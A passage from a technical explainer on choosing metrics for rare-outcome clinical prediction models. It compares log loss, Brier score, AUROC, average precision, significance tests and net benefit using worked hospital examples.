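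The next table gives the expected excess over the best possible score for a patient with a true risk of 1%.

| Prediction | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.00008 |
| 0.5% | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.071 | 0.0081 |

When a patient's true risk is 1%, log loss penalises a tenfold overestimate about 5 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, while the Brier score penalises it 100 times as much. A developer using the Brier score would therefore hardly notice if a model predicted a risk of 0.1% for these patients.

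Predictions of 0 and 2% also have equally good Brier scores here. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), Serafini, Naylor and colleagues point out that, for any true risk below 50%, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true risk. They suggest using log loss where overconfidence could lead to deaths and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

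In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. His example is an event with a true probability of 10%. One forecaster says it will never happen, and the other gives it a 25% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.1000 for the first and 0.1125 for the second, so the first forecaster scores better. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because the first forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten, while the second is only somewhat too high.

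Jewson concedes that the argument rests on intuition. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows more generally that if two forecasts are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, log loss ranks the less certain one higher. For a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 15% has an excess log loss of 0.011, compared with 0.021 for a prediction of 5%. Their Brier scores are equal. Whether the less certain forecast should rank higher depends on how people will use it.

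### Every proper score averages over decisions

Log loss adds up the harm of wrong decisions over all thresholds, counting c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative at threshold c. Changing the weight given to each threshold produces other scores. If the model predicts p for a patient who has the event, a clinician misses that patient at every threshold above p. If the patient doesn't have the event, the clinician treats needlessly at every threshold up to p. Adding up these harms over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) for each, gives two penalties:

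penalty if the event happens = integral from p to 1 of (1 − c) × w(c) dc

penalty if it does not = integral from 0 to p of c × w(c) dc

With w(c) = 1 / (c × (1 − c)), the integrals are −ln(p) and −ln(1 − p), the two terms of log loss. With a constant weight of 1, they are (1 − p)² / 2 and p² / 2, half the Brier score.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome has this form, apart from some irregular cases. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version of the result to 1966. Schervish described scoring rules as "a way of averaging all simple two-decision problems" (quoted by Flores and colleagues). Dimitriadis and colleagues add that a score is strictly proper if almost every threshold has a positive weight.

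In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores and colleagues state that the Brier score equals the average harm over evenly weighted thresholds, but the proof in their appendix correctly gives twice that average. Over the hospital's 10,000 patients, model A's harm averages 33.8 across all thresholds, and its total Brier score is 67.6. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also gives the Brier score a constant weight of 2. The missing factor of 2 doesn't change which model scores better, but anyone who read the Brier score as an average harm would overstate the harm twofold.

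### Why model B does so badly on the Brier score

Log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, whereas the Brier score weights them equally. The Brier score therefore puts only a tenth of its weight on thresholds below 10%, which include those used for cancer referral and lung screening.

The table shows how much each model improves on predicting 1% for everyone, broken down by the thresholds at which the improvement arises. The figures are totals for the 10,000 patients.

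| Reduction in total score | Log loss, model A | Log loss, model B | Brier, model A | Brier, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds up to 4.5% | 69.0 | 116.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Thresholds above 4.5% | 99.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| All thresholds | 168.5 | 116.1 | 31.4 | 3.1 |

Model B leads to different decisions from the prevalence-only model only at thresholds between 0.125% and 4.5%, because both models flag everyone below that range and no one above it. Over thresholds up to 4.5%, model B improves both scores more than model A does. Model A overtakes it because of thresholds above 4.5%, which account for 91% of model A's improvement in Brier score and 59% of its improvement in log loss.

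The weights also explain Jewson's example. When the true risk is 10%, a prediction of 0 leads to the wrong decision at thresholds below 10%, and a prediction of 25% leads to the wrong decision at thresholds between 10% and 25%. The prediction of 25% is therefore better for a clinician with a 3% threshold, and the prediction of 0 is better for one with a 20% threshold. Jewson's intuition is right for decisions with low thresholds, which are common when the event is rare and serious.

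Log-likelihood and the Brier score would rank models A and B differently if 10% of the hospital's patients had the event and the models were recalibrated, with their sensitivities and false positive rates unchanged.

| At a prevalence of 10% | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden's R-squared | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues say disagreements between strictly proper scores are not uncommon, and they see no obvious reason to prefer one such score to all others. The range of thresholds that clinicians will use can be a reason. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score when the harms of false positives and false negatives are moderately unequal, and log loss when they are often extremely unequal.

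### A clinical objection that applies to both scores

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that the Brier score can rank tests in a clinically inappropriate order. Flores and colleagues reproduced one of the paper's simulations, in which 20% of patients have the disease.

| | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
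|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test is clearly the most useful option, but its Brier score is worse than that of treating no one. This is partly because the simulation codes a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative result as 0%. Log loss would be infinite for both tests with that coding.

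The figures correspond to a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50% for the first test, and the reverse for the second. Converting each result to the correct probability of disease gives Brier scores of 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific one, and log losses of 0.418 and 0.393. Both tests now beat the prevalence-only model, but the specific test still scores better on both measures because it is better at every threshold above 20%. Replacing the Brier score with log loss would therefore not meet the objection. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging over only the thresholds that clinicians consider plausible.

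### When one confident error costs everything

If a model gives a patient a risk of exactly 0 and the event happens, its log loss is infinite, however good its other predictions are. The Brier score penalizes a single prediction by at most 1. Jewson defends the infinite penalty by arguing that nobody can ever be completely certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says log loss makes sense for someone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

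Clinicians seldom need that distinction. The penalty is infinite only because it includes thresholds close to 0, where a missed case counts as vastly worse than a false alarm. Thresholds above 0.1% add only 6.9 to the penalty. A prediction of 0 may also be an artifact of the algorithm. For example, a random forest averages the proportions of events in the final groups that its trees assign a patient to, so it predicts a risk of 0 if none of those groups contained an event.

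Software usually avoids infinite values by clipping, which means raising any prediction below a chosen floor to that floor. The choice of floor can determine which model scores better. Suppose a revised model A gave a risk of 0 to two of the patients in its low-risk group who had the event, and kept its other predictions unchanged.

| Floor | Penalty for each of the two patients | Total log loss, revised model A | Total log loss, model B |
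|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | infinite | 443.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 450.4 | 443.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 408.9 | 443.9 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 395.1 | 443.9 |

Model B has the higher log-likelihood with the lowest floor, and the revised model A has the higher log-likelihood with the other two floors. Nothing about the patients justifies choosing a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ over one of 10⁻⁶. The two predictions of zero would raise model A's total Brier score by only 0.02.

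*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that the score becomes improper if software applies the floor only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. For example, with a floor of 0.1% and a patient whose true risk is 0.05%, predictions of 0 and 0.05% score the same if the event happens, because the floor raises both to 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, a prediction of 0 scores slightly better. Predicting 0 therefore has a better expected score than predicting the true risk.

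Clipping predictions at a floor before calculating either penalty avoids this problem. Flores and colleagues proved that the clipped score is still proper, although no longer strictly proper, because all predictions below the floor score the same. By the Schervish representation, clipping at 0.1% amounts to ignoring every decision threshold below 0.1%. A developer can therefore justify a floor by setting it below the lowest threshold that any clinician would use. Reporting the floor, and how many patients with the event had predictions below it, lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of floor.

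### Errors in the records

Serafini and colleagues note that a few observations can unduly influence likelihood-based comparisons. In clinical data, some of those observations may be wrong. If a coding error records an event for a healthy patient, the log loss is 4.6 for a model that predicted 1% and 9.2 for one that predicted 0.01%, even though the second prediction was closer to the truth.

Suppose 10,000 patients each have a true risk of 0.01%, so that about one of them has the event, and the records wrongly show an event for one in every thousand of the rest. The records then contain about 11 events. A model that predicts 0.11% for everyone has an expected total log loss about 16 lower than a model that predicts the true risk, and a total Brier score 0.01 lower. Both scores favor the model that matches the faulty records, but the difference in log loss could change which model is chosen,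 and the difference in Brier score almost never would.

A developer can check for this by listing the patients who add most to the difference in log loss between two models. With a rare outcome, most of them will be patients with a recorded event and a very low predicted risk, and there may be few enough to review by hand. If correcting or removing a few records reverses the order of the models, log loss is not a sound basis for choosing between them.

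## How reliable is a comparison based on few events?

The reliability of a comparison depends mainly on how many patients have the event. Data from 10,000 patients with 20 events give a less precise estimate of a model's AUROC than data from 1,000 patients with 100 events.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a standard error for AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on E events and N non-events, it is the square root of

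[A × (1 − A) + (E − 1) × (Q1 − A²) + (N − 1) × (Q2 − A²)] / (E × N)

Q1 is the chance that two random events both rank above the same non-event, and Q2 is the chance that one event ranks above two random non-events. Hanley and McNeil approximated Q1 as A / (2 − A) and Q2 as 2A² / (1 + A). At an AUROC of 0.85, Q1 − A² is 0.0166 and Q2 − A² is 0.0586. With 100 events and 9,900 non-events, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.1, 1.6 and 580. The last term is by far the largest, and dividing it by E × N cancels the number of non-events, leaving roughly 0.0586 / E.

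| Patients | Events | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many events. Repeated measurements on the same people don't help much. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people still amount to 30 independent observations for a claim about new people. Similarly, a sepsis model that predicts every hour can produce thousands of rows from 20 patients with sepsis.

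### Average precision and the top of the list

Average precision can move sharply when a few highly ranked patients change. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients and 10 events, at ranks 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.845 | 0.352 |
| Two non-events move from the bottom to the top | 0.843 | 0.208 |
| The last event moves from rank 800 to rank 1,000 | 0.825 | 0.351 |

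Changing the ranking of just two patients in 1,000 can cut average precision by 41% while barely changing AUROC. If a single patient who had the event falls to the bottom of the ranking, AUROC drops much more than average precision.

Boyd and two colleagues compared interval methods for AUPRC in 2013. One of the two they recommended works on the log-odds scale, so it can't go below 0 or above 1:

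log-odds of AUPRC ± 1.96 / √(E × AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC))

For model A's average precision of 0.326, the formula gives an interval of 0.24 to 0.42 with 100 events and 0.16 to 0.55 with 20. It uses the number of events but not the number of patients.

Another common method is the percentile bootstrap. Software draws a new sample of the same size from the test patients, with replacement, and recalculates the metric. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 such samples for ADNEX, with 434 events in the original data, and obtained intervals of 0.86 to 0.91 for AUPRC and 0.89 to 0.93 for AUROC. With only 20 events among 10,000 patients, the number of events in a bootstrap sample would typically range from about 12 to 29, so the prevalence, and therefore the chance level of AUPRC, would vary more than twofold. The bootstrap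 also can't account for kinds of patients who are missing from the original data.

### Comparing two models on the same patients

Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ clearly, because a sample that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

The standard error of the difference between two AUROCs depends on r, the correlation between the two estimates. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.024, the difference has a standard error of 0.034 when the models are tested on separate patients (r = 0), but 0.015 when r is 0.8.

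DeLong's test is the usual paired test for AUROC. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026) explains that the test divides the difference between two AUROCs by its standard error, estimated from comparisons between events and non-events. For AUPRC, researchers can bootstrap the difference, keeping both models' predictions for each patient together. Log loss and the Brier score are simpler because each model has a penalty for every patient, so an ordinary paired analysis of the differences gives a confidence interval.

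The next table compares models A and B on the hospital's 100 events, again assuming that the two models' groupings are independent of each other among patients with the event and among those without it.

| | Better model | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | B | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Average precision | A | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| Total Brier score | A | 28.3 | 16.6 to 40.0 |
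| Total log loss | A | 52.4 | −0.5 to 105.2 |

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement between AUROC and average precision. Model A's lead on log loss is less certain, even though its likelihood was more than 10²² times model B's. Model A has the smaller penalty for 46 of the events and model B for the other 54, so large gains and losses partly cancel in the total. Four patients who had the event and were in model A's high-risk group but model B's low-risk group contribute 25.8 of the 52.4 difference in log-likelihood. The 9,900 patients without the event account for only 4% of the variance of that difference.

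One patient can decide the result when two models are more alike. Suppose a new model gives 99 of the 100 patients with events a probability 5% higher than the old model did, such as 2.1% instead of 2%, and both models have the same total loss for patients without the event. These 99 patients reduce the new model's total loss by 4.8 relative to the old model's. If the new model gives the last patient a probability of 0.01% where the old model gave 2%, that patient adds 5.3, and the old model has the lower total loss. About 37% of bootstrap samples would leave this patient out, and the new model would have the lower loss in all of them. A confidence interval from such data mostly reflects whether that patient was in the sample, and clipping the predictions would change the interval.

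Two models can have nearly the same score and still make different predictions. In data on hospital readmissions, Nakatani and Hashimoto found models with similar Brier scores that differed much more in how widely their predictions were spread and how well the errors tracked true risk. These two differences largely cancelled out in the Brier score.

### Testing an added predictor

Developers often want to know whether a new predictor, such as a blood marker, improves an existing model. The old model is then nested in the new one, because it is the new model with the marker's coefficient set to zero. The likelihood-ratio test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood, measured on the data used to fit both models, with a chi-squared distribution. For one added predictor, a gain of 1.92 is enough for p < 0.05. The Wald test, which divides the marker's coefficient by its standard error, usually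 gives a similar answer.

After testing whether a new marker is a significant predictor, many researchers also test whether adding it increases AUROC, and the two tests often disagree. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a study in which body mass index significantly predicted high-grade prostate cancer (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6).

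A study simulated datasets of 500 patients, half of whom had the event. When the new marker had no predictive value, the likelihood-ratio test was significant in 4% to 6% of datasets, close to the intended 5%, whereas DeLong's test was significant in at most 0.6%. When a moderately useful marker was added to an equally useful predictor, the likelihood-ratio test detected the improvement in 91% of datasets and DeLong's test in 36%. The likelihood-ratio test remained far more powerful at prevalences of 20% and 5%.

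In *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) simulated 100 events and 900 non-events. The existing predictor had an AUROC of 0.70, and adding the useful marker raised the true AUROC to about 0.72. The table shows how often each test was significant.

| | Useless marker | Useful marker |
|---|---|---|
| Wald test | 5.1% | 90.8% |
| DeLong's test | 0.2% | 28.0% |
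| Bootstrap of the change in AUROC, refitting both models each time | 1.4% | 66.6% |
| Change in AUROC, with the cutoff corrected to give 5% false positives | 5.0% | 79.9% |

In the last row, DeLong's test is corrected to have the right false positive rate, and most of the gap between it and the Wald test disappears. The gap is therefore mainly due to how researchers use DeLong's test. The remaining 11 percentage points come from using AUROC, which depends only on how the patients are ranked. Researchers can't use the corrected test in practice, because its cutoff came from 50,000 simulated datasets in which the marker was known to be useless.

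### Why DeLong's test fails here

*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) gives two reasons why DeLong's test can be unreliable for comparing fitted regression models. The test assumes that patients' predicted risks are independent of each other, but a fitted model calculates them all from coefficients estimated from the same patients. The test also assumes that a useless marker is as likely to lower AUROC as to raise it. In a regression, the marker's coefficient takes whichever sign fits the data better, so AUROC usually rises.

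In one simulation with a useless marker, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, while the test assumes a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The higher mean alone would produce too many false positives, but the variance is so low that the test produces too few. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, describe a similar 2012 finding by Demler and colleagues that the change in AUROC under these conditions is strongly skewed to the right, with a median near zero.

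A second test would be redundant even if it were valid. Pepe and colleagues proved that a new predictor leaves the AUROC of the true risks unchanged only if it leaves every patient's true risk unchanged. Ranking patients by true risk gives the highest possible ROC curve, so if the areas with and without the new predictor are equal, the two curves coincide, and the risks must then be equal too. The proof doesn't cover badly specified models, such as those that omit an important interaction. For these, Pepe and colleagues see a case for testing performance directly, on patients whose data weren't used to fit the models.

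In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) found that DeLong's test of AUROC had a false positive rate close to 5% with as few as 50 events when used as designed, to compare two fixed models on independent patients. They object that Vickers and colleagues blamed AUROC for the misuse of this test. They also built a different test of AUROC that was about as powerful as the likelihood-ratio test. But it assumes normally distributed predictors and uses their means and covariances, so it doesn't lose information by using ranks.

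They also simulated adding a useless marker to a model with 15 predictors and found a weakness of the likelihood-ratio test that matters for rare outcomes.

| Events | Non-events | Likelihood-ratio test | Wald test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 | 120 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 120 | 240 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| 480 | 480 | 5.5% | 5.4% |

With 30 events, the likelihood-ratio test gave twice as many false positives as it should. So a borderline p-value from a model with many predictors and few events is weak evidence.

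Seshan and colleagues argue that DeLong's test is invalid even on held-out patients when a new model is made by adding a marker to an old one. A useless marker's estimated coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so the marker adds noise and makes the new model's true AUROC slightly lower than the old model's. Equal AUROCs are therefore the wrong null hypothesis for testing whether the marker carries information. This doesn't matter to a hospital choosing between two finished models, because it wants to know which one ranks new patients better, including the effect of any noise. Chen and colleagues are right that DeLong's test can be used to answer that question.

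### A significant gain may be too small to matter

The likelihood-ratio test shows only that a predictor adds some information. In the hospital with 10,000 patients, a gain of 1.92 is a third of one percent of the prevalence-only model's total loss. Clinicians would be unlikely to order a new blood test for so small an improvement. Kerr (2023) writes in course notes that it takes far stronger evidence to show that a predictor is useful than to show that it is statistically significant.

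Pepe and colleagues recommend a single test of the new predictor's coefficient, followed by an estimate of the improvement. In 284 patients with a suspected narrowing of the kidney artery, 67 of whom had it, adding a blood measure of kidney function raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. More informatively, doctors could still find 80% of the cases while sending 31% rather than 44% of unaffected patients for a risky invasive test.

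The estimate also needs a confidence interval. Enserro and Miller compared several kinds in simulations and found that the percentile bootstrap was the most reliable, while intervals based on a normal distribution were suitable only for strong predictors. Some current studies follow the recommended order. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026) used the likelihood-ratio test as its primary test and reported the change in AUROC descriptively. None of the six indices was significant, so the intervals showed how large an improvement was still compatible with the data.

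Researchers can also build the smallest worthwhile improvement into the test. Pepe and colleagues suggest testing whether the gain exceeds a stated minimum. *Comparing Genomic Prediction Models by Means of Cross Validation* (2021), a paper on plant breeding, proposes a margin within which two models count as equivalent in practice. Setting the margin requires judgement about the decision the model will inform.

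### Picking the best of many models

A developer who tries many models and keeps the one with the highest score will usually overestimate how good it is. The table shows the average estimated AUROC of the highest-scoring model when all the models have a true AUROC of 0.85 and the correlation between their estimates is 0.8.

| Events in the test data | Best of 10 models | Best of 50 models |
|---|---|---|
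| 100 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| 20 | 0.887 | 0.904 |

Significance tests don't protect against this if the developer first picks the top-scoring model and then tests it against the others. Among ten equally good models, the gap between the best and the worst averages 2.2 standard errors, enough for p < 0.05. *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models* (2026), a study of deaths within 30 days of hip fracture surgery, used DeLong's test to compare the best-performing model with each of the others. The study did not adjust for multiple comparisons and cautioned readers to interpret the results accordingly.

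The remedy is to measure the chosen model's performance on patients whose data played no part in choosing it. When the outcome is rare, this test set contains few events, so the estimate is imprecise. If the hospital set aside 30% of its patients, the test set would contain about 30 events, and an AUROC of 0.85 would have a confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.94.

Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully. The developer divides the patients into, for example, five parts and holds out each in turn. Each time, the developer chooses a model by running a second round of cross-validation within the other four parts, then tests it on the held-out part. With five parts at both levels and 20 candidate models, this means fitting 505 models. The result estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the selection. Baygin and colleagues warn that the standard deviation across the parts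 isn't a proper measure of uncertainty, because the models share much of their training data.

### How many events are enough?

Under an older rule of thumb, testing a model on new patients requires at least 100 events, and preferably 200. At an AUROC of 0.85, the confidence interval is about ±0.05 with 100 events and ±0.03 with 200. Newer guidance by Richard Riley and colleagues replaces the fixed number with a calculation. Researchers decide how precisely they need to know the model's calibration, AUROC and net benefit, work out the sample size for each, and use the largest.

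Comparing two models can take many more events than testing one. The next table shows how many events are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in AUROC between two models at p < 0.05. It uses the Hanley–McNeil approximation and assumes both AUROCs are near 0.85.

| Difference in AUROC | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 184 | 74 | 37 |
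| 0.02 | 1,150 | 460 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 1,840 | 920 |

*Which score best predicts new-onset AF after primary PCI in STEMI?* (2026) compared four scores for predicting an irregular heartbeat after emergency treatment for a heart attack. It calculated that detecting a difference of 0.05 required at least 72 events. With an expected event rate of 8%, that meant 900 patients, and it aimed for 1,100 to allow for missing data.

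At a prevalence of 1%, the same number of events would require 7,200 patients. Detecting a difference of 0.02 at a correlation of 0.8 would require 46,000 patients. The study comparing the two ovarian failure models for childhood cancer survivors had 50 events, and the models differed by 0.02 in AUROC.

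## Which metric fits which clinical decision?

Net benefit fits decisions that clinicians make patient by patient at a known risk threshold. If a hospital has a fixed number of places, the developer should count the events among the patients each model would select. If patients will see their own predicted risks, the probabilities have to be accurate, so the developer needs a calibration plot and a proper score such as log-likelihood.

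### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) point out in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* that sensitivity and specificity don't show whether using a model would do more good than harm. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006, puts benefits and harms on one scale. The threshold t sets the exchange rate between them:

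net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and a model that flagged every patient with the event and no one else would have a net benefit equal to the prevalence. Some researchers divide net benefit by the prevalence so that its maximum is 1. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists dislike this because prevalence is an important part of a model's usefulness.

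A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each model, for treating everyone and for treating no one. The table gives points on these curves for the hospital with 10,000 patients. Each figure is net benefit multiplied by 10,000, which equals the number of true positives minus the weighted number of false positives.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
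| 0.5% | 50.3 | 80.4 | 50.3 |
| 1% | 39.9 | 70.7 | 0 |
| 1.51% | 39.8 | 60.7 | −51.8 |
| 2.5% | 39.7 | 41.0 | −153.8 |
| 3% | 39.7 | 30.9 | −206.2 |
| 10% | 38.9 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 0 | −9,800 |

Model B is better at thresholds from about 0.13% to 2.6%, and model A is better from about 2.6% to 80%. Below this whole range both models flag everyone, and above it neither flags anyone.

Around a threshold of 2.6%, each model flags its high-risk group. Model B then finds 50 more events than model A but produces 1,900 more false positives, or 38 for each extra event, which is why the curves cross there. The hospital should use model B if it would accept more than 38 false positives to find one more event, and model A otherwise.

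Wrong probabilities can make net benefit negative even when a model ranks patients well. At a threshold of 3%, the version of model B trained on balanced data flags all 10,000 patients, so its net benefit is −206 and the hospital would do better to treat no one. However, as Flores and colleagues note in their paper on clinical priorities, a model used at only one threshold just has to put each patient's risk on the correct side of that threshold. It doesn't need to be calibrated everywhere.

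The threshold has to come from the harms and benefits of the treatment. Van Calster and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold that maximises a statistic such as the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Maximising the Youden index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implies that the best threshold is the prevalence. In the hospital that would be 1%, whether the next step was a blood test or an operation. When clinicians disagree about the threshold, the developer can plot the curve over the range they consider reasonable. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one throughout its range of 5% to 40%.

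### Why the better log-likelihood doesn't settle the choice

Model B is the right choice for a cheap follow-up test, even though model A has the better log-likelihood. Suppose the follow-up is a blood test and clinicians would accept 99 unnecessary tests to find one more case, which implies a risk threshold of 1%. Choosing model A would then reduce the net benefit from 70.7 to 39.9 true positives per 10,000 patients.

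Model A's entire lead on log-likelihood comes from thresholds above 4.5%, which are irrelevant to the blood test. If the next step were an operation with a threshold of 10%, model A would be the right choice and model B would be useless. The hospital could use model B to decide whom to test and model A to decide whom to operate on. A proper score measures how good the probabilities are, but the hospital still has to identify which decision it faces.

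### Two questions about the decision

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores and colleagues sort metrics by whether clinicians can decide about each patient separately or patients compete for a fixed number of places. They also sort them by whether the developer knows the threshold, or the number of places, when choosing the model.

| | Separate decisions | Fixed number of places |
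|---|---|---|
| Known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the patients selected |
| Uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or AUPRC |

When the number of places is known, the harms of each error no longer affect the choice of model. Suppose a model selects K patients, P patients have the event, and a false positive costs c and a missed case 1 − c. The total harm is

c × (K − true positives) + (1 − c) × (P − true positives) = c × K + (1 − c) × P − true positives

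Only the number of true positives differs between models, so precision, recall and net benefit among the K patients all rank the models in the same order.

The entry for an uncertain number of places is weaker because, as Hand and Anagnostopoulos object, AUROC treats every number of places as equally likely. If the hospital expected to have between 50 and 400 places, model A would find 40 to 42 events and model B 2 to 18, yet model B has the higher AUROC. AUPRC correctly ranks model A higher here, but averaging the number of events each model finds over the plausible range of places would be a more direct comparison.

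Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) take a similar approach for medical images in *Metrics Reloaded*. They ask researchers to describe their problem in a "problem fingerprint" before choosing a metric. The fingerprint includes class imbalance and what users need from the algorithm, among other things.

### Leaving out thresholds no clinician would use

Most clinicians have a rough idea of the risk threshold at which they would act, so they need a metric that averages over a limited range of thresholds, rather than one that uses a single threshold or all of them. Assel and colleagues objected to the Brier score for this reason. A clinician deciding on a biopsy might consider thresholds from 5% to 20%, but the Brier score weights a threshold of 90% as heavily as one of 10%.

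Assel and colleagues compared two diagnostic tests and found that the specific one had the better Brier score but the sensitive one was more useful at low thresholds. At a threshold of 5%, even treating everyone had a higher net benefit than the specific test (0.158 against 0.098), despite a poor Brier score of 0.80.

They also object that the Brier score can rank tests differently when prevalence changes, but net benefit can too. The sensitive test's sensitivity and false positive rate are each 45 percentage points higher than the specific test's, so the sensitive test has the higher net benefit when prevalence is above the threshold, and the specific test has the higher net benefit when prevalence is below it. This change in ranking is sensible, so the objection about implausible thresholds is stronger.

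Flores and colleagues accept that objection and restrict the score to a plausible range from a to b. Software first clips the predictions at both ends of the range, and clips the outcomes, coded 0 and 1, in the same way. Then

average harm from a to b = (Brier score of clipped predictions − Brier score of clipped outcomes) / (2 × (b − a))

The paper's theorem again leaves out the factor of 2, but this doesn't change how the models rank. Log loss also has a restricted version, which weights thresholds evenly on the log-odds scale.

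When Flores and colleagues restricted the Brier score to thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scored 0.12 and the specific test 0.18, so the order matched net benefit at 5%. Their reproduction of the example seems to contain a mistake elsewhere, because it lists a worse Brier score for a "well calibrated" model (0.17) than for a version that underestimates risk (0.15). That can't happen if the first model is calibrated. The original values were 0.139 and 0.154, respectively. The two tests have the same Brier scores in both papers, so the argument still holds.

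Whether model A or model B does better depends on the range of thresholds chosen. The table shows average harm over the 10,000 patients, with all thresholds in each range weighted equally.

| Range of thresholds | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 59.3 | 38.5 | B |
| 1% to 3% | 59.0 | 48.0 | B |
| 1% to 5% | 58.5 | 66.4 | A |
| 0 to 100% | 33.8 | 48.0 | A |

If the range starts at 1%, the result changes when the upper end passes about 4.1%. A developer should therefore agree on the range with clinicians before seeing the scores, and show the decision curve so that readers can try other ranges.

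Flores and colleagues also tested restricted scores on their breast cancer models. Guidelines recommend offering preventive drugs at different thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers included a version of XGBoost modified to use a 2% decision threshold during training.

| | Logistic regression with breast density | XGBoost | Modified XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
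| Log loss, all thresholds | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is the worst of the three over all thresholds but the best over the range that matters for the drugs, where its score is about 20% lower (lower is better). Its probabilities are much less accurate overall, so it would be a poor choice for telling patients their risk.

Another reply to Assel and colleagues is to keep all thresholds but give more weight to the relevant ones. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes weights that peak at a threshold chosen by experts. Flores and colleagues object that experts would also have to say how quickly the weights fall on either side of the peak, which is harder than naming a lowest and a highest threshold. The shape of the weights matters when events are rare. For example, weights that follow a Beta(2,8) distribution peak at 12.5%,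 and only 2% of the weight is on thresholds below 2.6%, where model B is better.

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026), recommend selecting models by average net benefit, or by a local AUROC, within a clinically meaningful range. Flores and colleagues argue that average net benefit is hard to interpret, because net benefit gives a true positive the same value at every threshold even if patients value treatment differently. This hardly matters for rare events, because net benefit equals the prevalence minus harm / (1 − t), and the divisor only changes from 0.99 to 0.97 between thresholds of 1% and 3%. Average net benefit and average harm therefore favour model B by similar margins. A local AUROC is less dependable. If it used only patients with predicted risks between 1% and 3%, it would be undefined for models A and B, because neither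 predicts any risk in that range.

### Are costly missed cases a reason to use AUROC?

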